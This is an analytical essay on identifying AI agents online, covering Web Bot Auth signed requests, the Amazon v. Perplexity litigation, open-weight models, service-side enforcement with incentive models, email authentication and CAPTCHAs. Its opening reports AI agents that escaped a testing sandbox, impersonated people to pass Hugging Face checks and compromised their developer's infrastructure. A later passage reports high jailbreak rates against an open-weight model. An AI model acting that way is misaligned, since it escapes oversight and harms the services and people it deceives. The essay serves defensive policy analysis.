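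The reply is that the agents had hardly any agent infrastructure to defeat. None of the public accounts describes a site that required a signed ID from these agents, or an agent that forged one. The sites relied on passwords and bot detection, or had no protection. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) presents the incidents as a task for the identity industry, which is working on verifiable trust and human approval for agents and would profit from this conclusion. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, also blamed the infrastructure more than the models. He said in SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that security boundaries must sit outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't override them. But he was talking about barriers, and an ID is a barrier only if services refuse agents without one.

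The reply is right that the incidents were not a trial of signed agent IDs, so they can't show whether such IDs would have worked. The objection is stronger on credentials in general, because Hugging Face did have checks and the agents passed some of them by posing as other people. An agent ID is also a credential, and it will do better only if the agent can't reach its private key. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and a company might well use similar systems to run the software that labels its agents' traffic or to store their logs. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which suggests that better security alone would not have been enough.

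Activity records worked better than the other oversight measures in these incidents. Weeks or months later, OpenAI could use them to establish what an agent had done on a particular morning in June, and in several cases could quote the reasoning that led to it. This is fairly good evidence that such records remain useful with agents more capable than a shopping assistant, although nobody read them in time to prevent anything and long logs are hard to interpret.

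This evidence comes from a cooperative operator, however. OpenAI ran the agents, kept the logs, paid for the search and chose to publish some of the results. Even this cooperation had limits. Seetharaman and colleagues repeat an earlier Reuters report that company lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI denies. According to Hashim, Google discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies in May, but disclosed this only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in September. Someone running an open-weight model who wanted to stay hidden could keep no logs.

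## Websites that ask agents to sign their requests

The moderator of the German wiki couldn't tell which company's agents were posting there, because nothing in their requests reliably identified it. Web Bot Auth is a protocol meant to provide that identification. Automated visitors sign their requests, and the website uses the signatures to check which service sent them. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed the protocol in May 2025.

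### How websites recognise software now

The user-agent string, the text software uses to identify itself to websites, is easy to fake. Google's Gary Illyes says impersonating the company's search crawler takes 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). Even an honest agent may send a misleading string. An agent built on Chrome's software may have to identify itself as Chrome so that pages display properly, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the Web Bot Auth standard. Network addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them to many customers, which is why the wiki's records led only to Microsoft.

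A website can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that particular crawlers should not visit. The convention dates from 1994 and relies on crawlers to read the file and comply, since the server will still deliver a listed page to anyone who requests it. The file identifies crawlers by the names they give themselves, so a crawler that changes its name escapes any rule written for the old one.

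Many sites try to detect software from its behaviour. Gradient's *Why Web Authentication Breaks for AI Agents*, a post by an investor in agent companies, lists signals they use, such as click speed, mouse movements, device characteristics, and logins from two distant places within a short time. Nearly all of these test whether the visitor is human, so an honest agent fails along with a malicious one.

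Most sites hardly check automated visitors. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of bot to 21,491 popular websites. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% let all ten through.

A dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity in August 2025 shows how little these methods can settle. Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity's search service about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity fetched the pages from other IP addresses while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, and it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for traffic from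 Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI developers.

Signatures would have settled only part of this dispute. They could have shown which requests Perplexity admitted to sending, but the dispute was about requests it did not admit to sending.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. Suppose a travel company's agent wants to read a page on a hotel's website.

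1. The travel company generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. For each request, its software lists what the signature will cover. This includes at least the hotel's domain and the address of the directory, together with the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
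3. The software signs this list with the private key and adds the result to the request.
4. The hotel's server, or a security company in front of it, fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. It checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid", or "unverified" if it could not get the key.
6. The hotel applies its own policy, which might be to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or turn it away.

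In symbols, the agent sends

*s* = Sign(private key, hotel's domain, directory address, time signed, expiry, key fingerprint, label).

The hotel identifies the agent by its directory address, not its key, so the travel company can replace the key and the hotel will still recognise the agent. The hotel also has to record which directory each key came from. Otherwise, an attacker could introduce a key through their own directory, then use it to sign a request that names the travel company's directory. The hotel would recognise the key and attribute the request to the travel company, which would have no way to notice.

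The minimum signature is tied to the hotel's domain but not to a particular page or action, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). The signer can also cover the page, and can cover the body of the request by adding a hash of it. The designers left this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. But the details of an order are usually in the body, so a minimum signature doesn't protect them.

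The protocol also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The company can remove the key from its directory, but sites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire. In the draft's example directory, that takes a day, whereas the Agent Name Service aims for five minutes.

Like any digital signature, a valid signature proves only that the signer controls a key, in this case one published at that address. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other standards, so a shop would still need something like an access token to know what a customer had permitted the agent to do.

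The signature may not distinguish one customer's agent from another's either. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which runs other companies' agents, signs all their requests with one key, though Rijo reports that Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which servers can see the intermediary but not the user.

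### Who signs and who checks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The IETF's record for *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* shows that the group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but it did not adopt its first draft until 1 September. Cloudflare had already been using the signatures in its verified bots programme since July 2025.

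| Agent or service | What it signs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Its outgoing requests |
| Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Browser traffic, with a shared key |
| Meta's Muse, a personal assistant | A fairly small number of requests since about 12 October 2026 |

Meta did not announce that it had started signing requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, discovered the signing and inferred from the traffic that Meta was running a test. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its own customers. Vercel and Shopify, which host websites and online shops, have also added support. Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and to treat signatures as a supplement.

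No one seems to have published the share of automated traffic that is signed, but two sets of figures allow a rough guess about agents. In October 2026, Meta's Muse sent 59% of the agent requests seen by HUMAN Security, another company that sells bot detection, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). If Meta signed fewer than one in seven of Muse's requests, as Segura's description suggests, then more than half of these agent requests were unsigned. This assumes that HUMAN and DataDome see similar traffic, and it leaves out any agent that HUMAN mistook for a person.

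### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

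Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts while posing as ordinary Chrome, and that Perplexity had quickly got around a technical block. Amazon wanted shopping agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision on whether to admit them.

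Perplexity replied that the assistant acts with the user's credentials and permission, so it has the user's rights and should look no different to a website. This is a better argument for letting the assistant in than for letting it hide that it is an agent. If someone sends a friend to the bank with a signed letter, the friend has permission to be there, but the bank can still reasonably want to know that it is dealing with the friend. But Amazon wanted to identify agents partly so that it could turn them away, and Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* records Perplexity's claim that Amazon's real purpose was to stifle rivals in AI.

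In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's AI assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that the assistant entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

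The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. When the user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. At the hearing in June, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

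On 4 August, the court lifted the ban. It held that the law applies to people and that the assistant is a tool, so it is the user who enters Amazon's site. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit itself returns to Judge Chesney's court.

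The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon probably can't use anti-hacking law against the maker of an agent that works like Comet. It did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. A shop may still refuse such an agent, but it has to recognise the agent to do so.

The ruling also affects how companies will build agents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), advises developers to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the sites their agents use. That advice favours agents that run on the user's machine, which are the hardest to identify because they use the customer's real browser and home network. Their requests are also harder to sign, because a private key shipped inside a browser is on a computer that someone else controls. A company that runs agents in the cloud can keep the key on its own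 servers.

### Why an agent might prefer not to sign

Perplexity's refusal to identify its assistant made commercial sense, since Amazon had already said it would not allow the assistant on its site. Other sites may charge agents they can identify. Cloudflare began a trial of "pay per crawl", which lets websites bill crawlers for access, on the same day it added signatures to its verified bots programme. Rijo observes that a site has to identify a crawler before billing it.

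A simple calculation shows when signing is worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of a visit to the agent's operator and *f* the fee for signed agents. Let *p* be the chance that the site admits the agent if it signs, and *q* the chance if it doesn't. Signing pays only if

*p*(*V* − *f*) > *qV*.

If a visit is worth $1 and the fee is 10 cents, an agent that signs and is always admitted nets 90 cents per visit. It does better unsigned if it can get in more than 90% of the time. If the site blocks every agent it recognises, the chance of admission when signed, *p*, is zero, and signing never benefits the agent. At the sites that let in all ten of DataDome's test visitors, the chance of admission when unsigned, *q*, is close to one for fairly ordinary bots, so even a free signature would give them little or no extra access.

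The formula leaves out some benefits of signing. A company may sign to stop impostors from damaging its name, or because a payment scheme requires it. Visa and Mastercard, for instance, worked with Cloudflare on agent card payments that build on Web Bot Auth. Browserbase supports the protocol because websites' defences against abuse also block its customers' legitimate agents. These reasons apply mainly to established businesses that expect to return to the same sites. Meunier and Major accept this limit. Their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and it does not stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

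Websites could give agents a reason to sign by treating unsigned visitors worse. The protocol lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. But ordinary people's browsers don't sign their requests either, so a site that demanded signatures from everyone would lock out its human customers. To demand them only from agents, it would need another way to tell which visitors are agents. Meunier and Major warn that a site can't infer from a missing signature whether the sender is automated, human or evasive.

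Sites therefore have more to gain by offering signed agents benefits that unsigned ones can't get, such as faster access or lower prices. Blocking all identified agents, or charging them more than the visit is worth, mostly punishes those that identify themselves honestly.

### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone can create a key and a directory, so most sites won't know whether to trust a signer they have never heard of. Many will leave the decision to the company that already filters their traffic. An operator that wants good standing with Cloudflare has to register its directory and apply to the company's programme. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that the programme is centralised and curated, requires applicants to have a minimum volume of traffic, and removes bots that become inactive. The post calls this quality control for paying customers but also gatekeeping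 for the rest of the web.

The minimum volume is the most worrying requirement, because a new operator may not be able to build up enough traffic without already having access. Cloudflare also has several interests in the outcome. One of its engineers co-wrote the draft standard, and the company sells bot protection and runs the trial that charges crawlers. Removing Perplexity from its list may have been justified, but Cloudflare both made the accusation and ruled on it, and the decision could affect every customer that relied on the list.

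The protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper. A website can fetch an operator's key and check the signature without any prior arrangement, and free software for doing so exists for common web servers. The risk is that websites will leave the decision to filtering companies because it is convenient. If two or three of these companies decide for most websites, their lists will work much like licences, even though the standard is open. Concentration among agent operators could add to this risk, because when two companies send 89% of recognised agent traffic, a busy shop may admit those two and ignore everyone else.

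### Signatures and more capable agents

The cryptographic part of Web Bot Auth, like the signature checks in agent IDs, should work unchanged for more capable agents, but the incentive to sign is likely to weaken as agents improve. Sites currently catch some unsigned agents because they click too fast or move the mouse oddly. More capable agents should be better at imitating people. This raises *q* in the calculation above and leaves less to gain from signing. An agent that runs inside a customer's own browser barely needs to imitate anything. The share of capable agents that sign could therefore fall even if the protocol works perfectly, unless companies sign for other reasons, such as law or reputation.

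The most dangerous agents remain the least likely to sign their requests. Signatures would still make these agents somewhat easier to find, because a site could set aside traffic signed by known companies and look harder at the rest, though the rest would include nearly all of its human visitors.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) suggests that services check signatures and permissions where an agent presents them. Services should also limit important actions, whoever performs them, with spending caps, an extra confirmation from the customer, and a way to undo mistakes. These limits apply even to an agent that looks like a person, because they apply to people too. For example, a bank that already delays large transfers to new payees can do so without knowing whether a human or an agent requested them.

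Unlike signatures, such limits make everyone wait or answer an extra question, so services will tolerate them for a large bank transfer but hardly for reading a page or posting on a wiki. The confirmation is also only as reliable as the channel it uses. If the agent can read the customer's messages, it may be able to answer "yes" itself.

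## Open-weight agents and enforcement by the services they use

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware decides alone whether the agent signs its requests, carries an ID or keeps a log, and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. So an ID system could cover every commercial agent and still miss self-hosted agents whose operators mean harm.

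Open-weight agents are also capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that built Anthropic's business. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

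Open-weight models' safeguards are weak even before anyone removes them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of two other open-weight models.

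A ban on new open-weight releases would not retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

### How long closed models stay ahead

By the newest estimate, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. If the lag were years, it might be enough for now to cover only agents built on closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared, and it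 will shrink again when one does. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates vary with the ability they measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks general ability, while Mozilla fitted a trend to the length of the tasks models can complete, probably the closest measure to agents' work. AISI tested hacking ability, and so did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with those on private ones.

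| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
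| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can't train a model on test questions they haven't seen, so the longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The lag in hacking seems to have shortened, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Covering only closed models would therefore be enough for roughly three to seven months after a dangerous ability first appears in a public model, and perhaps for ten. One case closely fits this estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano and colleagues had described similar abilities in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. For comparison,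 the IETF's working group on signed web requests took almost eleven months just to adopt its first draft.

The labs may have more warning than these figures suggest, because they often have strong models before the public does. Hardware requirements also add some delay. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people who want to run the model will have to rent machines. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less.

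### What agents need from others

The usual reply is that an agent still needs websites, accounts, payments, computing power and ways to contact people to do much in the world. Counterparty enforcement gets agents to carry identification by having the services they need refuse those without it. Chan suggests that websites could adapt their existing anti-bot software to block every agent without a valid ID.

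Services can require identification from agents running on any model, because a hotel that asks for an ID doesn't need to know whose weights the agent uses. An honest operator can register an open-weight agent and sign its requests with their own key, just as a company can with a closed one, so the operators who stay unregistered are those who gain from it.

Each supplier could stop some harms and not others.

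| Supplier | Harms it could stop or limit | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and account providers | Fake reviews, mass sign-ups, bulk buying of tickets | Posing as a human visitor |
| Banks and payment companies | Fraud and extortion, by blocking the payout | Accounts in other people's names, cryptocurrency |
| Phone and email companies | Mass scam calls and phishing | Hijacked accounts |
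| Cloud and model-hosting companies | Any harm that needs a large rented model | Privately owned hardware, stolen access |

Most websites would struggle to require agent IDs because they also serve people, who don't have them. Chan and colleagues note that a service that deals only with agents can require an ID. This is harder for a service that also deals with ordinary software, which has no IDs either.

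Banks are better placed because the law already makes them identify their customers, and the card networks' schemes for agents could add a check on the agent itself. A bank can also act after a scam has fooled its victim but before the money has gone. Chan and colleagues suggest that phone calls an agent makes over the internet should carry the identity of the person who controls the agent.

Cloud companies have the broadest power because every agent needs a computer to run on. Chan and colleagues mention that an auditor could check whether a cloud company runs only agents that have passed safety tests, but they warn that this might achieve little if many people modify and deploy their own agents. A company that rents out bare machines may also not know what its customers run on them, and inspecting every customer's work would be a serious intrusion.

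An agent can cause some harms without anyone's cooperation. If it breaks into a server through a software flaw, the owner has no chance to refuse it service. The Medicare portal was an example. Such attacks are also getting cheaper. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each release.

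Whether services can still stop an attacker after a break-in depends partly on what the attacker wants next. An attacker who demands a ransom still has to collect it, which gives payment companies a chance to intervene, but one who wants to destroy data or spy on a rival needs nothing more from anyone. A break-in can also give the attacker what others have refused to provide, such as computing power from a hijacked server or a trusted sender address from a hijacked mailbox.

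Enforcement by outside services also misses advice, because a person who asks a model on their own computer how to make something dangerous deals with no such service until they try to buy materials. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. Sellers of laboratory supplies would have to do the enforcing here, by checking the buyer rather than the agent.

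### When identification pays

When services refuse unidentified agents, an operator's decision to join the identification system depends on what it stands to lose. Let *v* be the value of the activity to the operator, *r* the share of that value that comes from services that refuse unidentified agents, *c* the cost of identification, and *s* the sanctions the operator expects if identified.

An unidentified agent still earns (1 − *r*)*v* from the remaining services. An identified agent earns the full *v*, less the cost and the expected sanctions. Identification therefore pays when

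*v* − *c* − *s* > (1 − *r*)*v*,

which simplifies to

*r* > (*c* + *s*)/*v*.

As an illustration, suppose the activity is worth 100 and identification costs 5. An honest user might expect sanctions of 10, to allow for an unfair ban or a claim over an agent's mistake. This user benefits from identification once *r* exceeds (5 + 10)/100, or 15%. A fraudster who expects sanctions of 80 benefits only if *r* exceeds (5 + 80)/100, or 85%.

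Deployers who intend the most harm are the last to identify their agents, because they have the most to fear from identification. If the fraudster expected sanctions of 120, the threshold would be 125%, so an honest ID wouldn't be worthwhile even if every service refused unidentified agents. A law that made deployers liable for their agents would raise *s* for all deployers, including honest ones.

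Refusal can still reduce harm without identifying anyone. If *r* is 60%, the unidentified fraudster's earnings fall from 100 to 40, and some schemes will no longer cover their costs. This loss of business may affect a fraudster more than the incentive to register does.

The fraudster's third option is to use someone else's ID. Suppose a stolen or rented ID costs 20 and protects the fraudster from sanctions.

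| Share *r* | Honest user, no ID | Honest user, own ID | Fraudster, no ID | Fraudster, own ID | Fraudster, another's ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 85 | 50 | 15 | 80 |
| 90% | 10 | 85 | 10 | 15 | 80 |

The honest user registers once refusals become common, but the fraudster switches to another person's ID when *r* passes 20% and never uses their own. Getting the fraudster to use their own ID requires making borrowed IDs expensive or easy to trace, because more refusals by services won't do it.

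Refusals also count toward the condition only when they work. If services with 90% of the value refuse unidentified agents but recognise only half of them, the effective share is about 45%, which is enough to change an honest user's behaviour but far too little to change a fraudster's.

### What happened when email providers refused

Email has already been through something like this. Its original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Engineers later added three checks:

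- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature that the receiving server checks against a key published by the signing domain.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one verified by SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

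DMARC was necessary because SPF and DKIM do not verify the address the reader sees, as *Forward Pass* (2023) explains. A fraudster could pass SPF for their own domain while showing the reader a bank's address.

SPF dates from 2003, according to *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), but for two decades many senders did without these checks or set them up badly. Then the large mailbox providers began to insist. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced Google's rules for bulk senders with Yahoo's support, and both companies introduced requirements in February 2024. Google's apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. As Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets out, these senders must:

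- pass both SPF and DKIM;
- publish a DMARC record, though it may ask receivers to take no action;
- use a "From" domain that matches the one verified by SPF or DKIM;
- include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail;
- keep the rate at which users report their mail as spam below 0.3%.

A domain that reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Google introduced penalties gradually, then began stricter enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections. Yahoo's definition of a bulk sender is looser. According to Mailgun, an email delivery company, Yahoo's Marcel Becker believes any organisation that regularly sends mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender.

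Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025, requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC for domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts. Under its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that doesn't comply goes to the junk folder first, and Microsoft may later reject mail from senders who don't fix the problem. Rejected senders get a notice that their domain lacks the required level of authentication, according to *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

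The refusals changed what senders did. After Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022, Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to Kumaran. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the 2024 rules. Unauthenticated messages fell by 65%, or 265 billion that year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion share a baseline, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages remained. Google made the rules and supplied the figures, and Valimail sells email authentication, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

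The incentive condition explains this well. A business that sends newsletters can hardly do without Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook, so *r* is high. The checks cost little to set up and pose little risk to an honest sender.

Most phishing, however, passes the same checks. Darktrace (2026), a security company, detected 32 million phishing emails in 2025, and 70% of them passed DMARC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. In an earlier Darktrace sample of 17.8 million, 62% passed, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Darktrace sells protection against such mail. It may also have missed much of the phishing that failed DMARC because mailbox providers had already rejected it, which would raise the percentage that passed.

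*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing emails and 30.0% of clean emails passed DMARC in the company mailboxes it studied in January 2020. A phishing email was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely as a clean one to fail (89.6% against 70.0%), and a company that rejected every failure would have lost most of its legitimate mail. This sample is too different from the newer one for the two to show a trend.

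Attackers can pass email authentication checks by registering a domain and setting it up correctly. About 1.6 million of the 32 million phishing emails in Darktrace's data came from newly created domains. Attackers can also send from Google or Microsoft accounts, which Cloudflare says they frequently do. Such an email is authentic only in the sense that it came from the domain it names. Cloudflare adds that the authentication standards were not designed to detect dangerous content.

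This differs from the illustration, in which the fraudster held out until *r* reached 85%. A phisher who authenticates a new domain risks little more than losing that domain, so *s* is small and the threshold is low. Email authentication spread quickly among both honest and dishonest senders because it has few consequences. An agent ID linked to a legally responsible person would give a counterparty far more information, but it would also give fraudsters a stronger reason to avoid or steal one.

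Authentication still has two benefits. It makes a bank's exact address harder to forge, provided the bank has told receivers to reject messages that fail the check. Many domain owners haven't done so. Valimail (2026) put enforcement at 42%, although 78% knew about DMARC, the standard for giving that instruction. Authentication also gives Google a stable name to attach complaints to, which makes the spam limit enforceable. The limit applies to how senders behave, so a fraudster can't meet it just by setting up a domain correctly.

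### What refusal can do about open-weight agents

The experience with email suggests that a few large services can bring most honest operators into an identification system, including those who run open-weight models. Someone could then reach these operators when their agents go wrong. But nearly every bulk email sender needed the same handful of providers, and those providers had twenty-year-old standards ready to use. Even so, Google took two years from its announcement to strict enforcement, several times longer than open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones.

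Refusing agents that lack a valid ID is less effective when agents can use stolen or rented ones. A service may check an agent less carefully once it sees a valid ID, so a borrowed ID could get an agent further than having none. Hijacked email accounts already pose this problem because they carry their owners' good reputations. Services that keep monitoring agents' behaviour after admitting them will catch some of these cases.

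Small legitimate users may suffer more than determined criminals. The threshold (*c* + *s*)/*v* is high for a fraudster, who faces large expected sanctions *s*, and also for a hobbyist, whose activity has a small value *v*. With the same invented cost of 5, expected sanctions of 1 and an activity worth 10, identification is worthwhile for the hobbyist only when *r* exceeds 60%. If the activity is worth 4, identification is never worthwhile, and the hobbyist loses access as more services refuse. People often run open-weight models for good reasons, such as keeping their data at home, and a rule meant for criminals could push them towards the large companies' agents.

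The email rules start at 5,000 messages a day, so most small senders are exempt. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the 2024 requirements. Mistakes are also common. Cloudflare analysed a sample of 450 million emails and found that nearly 46% failed DMARC, and DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* reports that much of the failing mail was legitimate. Similar mistakes in agent IDs would lead services to refuse purchases and cancel bookings.

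A volume threshold works for spam, which does its damage in bulk, but works poorly for capable agents. Darktrace classed 41% of the phishing emails it detected as spear-phishing, which targets particular people, and such a campaign can stay far below 5,000 messages. One well-prepared message to a finance department can cost a company more than a million spam advertisements would. For agents, it would make more sense to base the threshold on potential harm.

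More capable agents will probably depend less on services that can refuse them. They should be better at passing for people, finding software flaws and persuading people to lend them accounts, all of which lower the effective *r*. Services that provide computing power will be the hardest to avoid, at least while the strongest open-weight models require rented machines.

To prevent break-ins, the months before open-weight models catch up are better used to repair software than to register agents. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairing such vulnerabilities protects a system whether or not the attacker has an ID, but only once the repairs reach the system's users, as the attacks on Firefox showed.

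## CAPTCHAs and the end of tests based on human ability

A website that refuses unidentified agents must tell them apart from human visitors, who carry no ID either. For about two decades, the usual way to do this was a CAPTCHA, a small task that people could do but software couldn't. AI has since become able to solve CAPTCHAs, as their inventors expected.

### A defence built on an unsolved problem

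In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote one of their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) cites this poll, and software that signed up for thousands of free email accounts a minute, among the reasons why websites need to know whether a visitor is human.

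Von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as an automated test that most humans can pass but current computer programs can't. They based the test on an unsolved problem in AI, such as reading distorted text, much as cryptography relies on hard mathematical problems. Anyone who wrote a program that passed would have made an advance in AI, which they considered a fair exchange for losing the test. They acknowledged that many AI researchers expected to solve all such problems eventually.

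The test doesn't need a large gap between people and software, because a website can widen a small one by repeating the test. Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles and the best program solves 10%. The website sets three puzzles and admits anyone who solves at least two. A visitor who solves each puzzle with probability *p* gets in with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

which is 97.2% for a person and 2.8% for the program. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is the human success rate and η the program's. Halving the gap therefore means about four times as many puzzles, and once the gap is gone, no number is enough.

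Von Ahn and colleagues also required the test's code to be public. Only the random choice of puzzle could be hidden, so a test that relied on a secret database didn't count as a CAPTCHA.

### From distorted words to invisible scores

The first widely used CAPTCHAs showed a distorted word for the visitor to type. By 2014, automated tools could read such words with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023). Websites moved on to photographs, and in a now familiar version, visitors select the tiles in a grid that show an object such as a fire hydrant.

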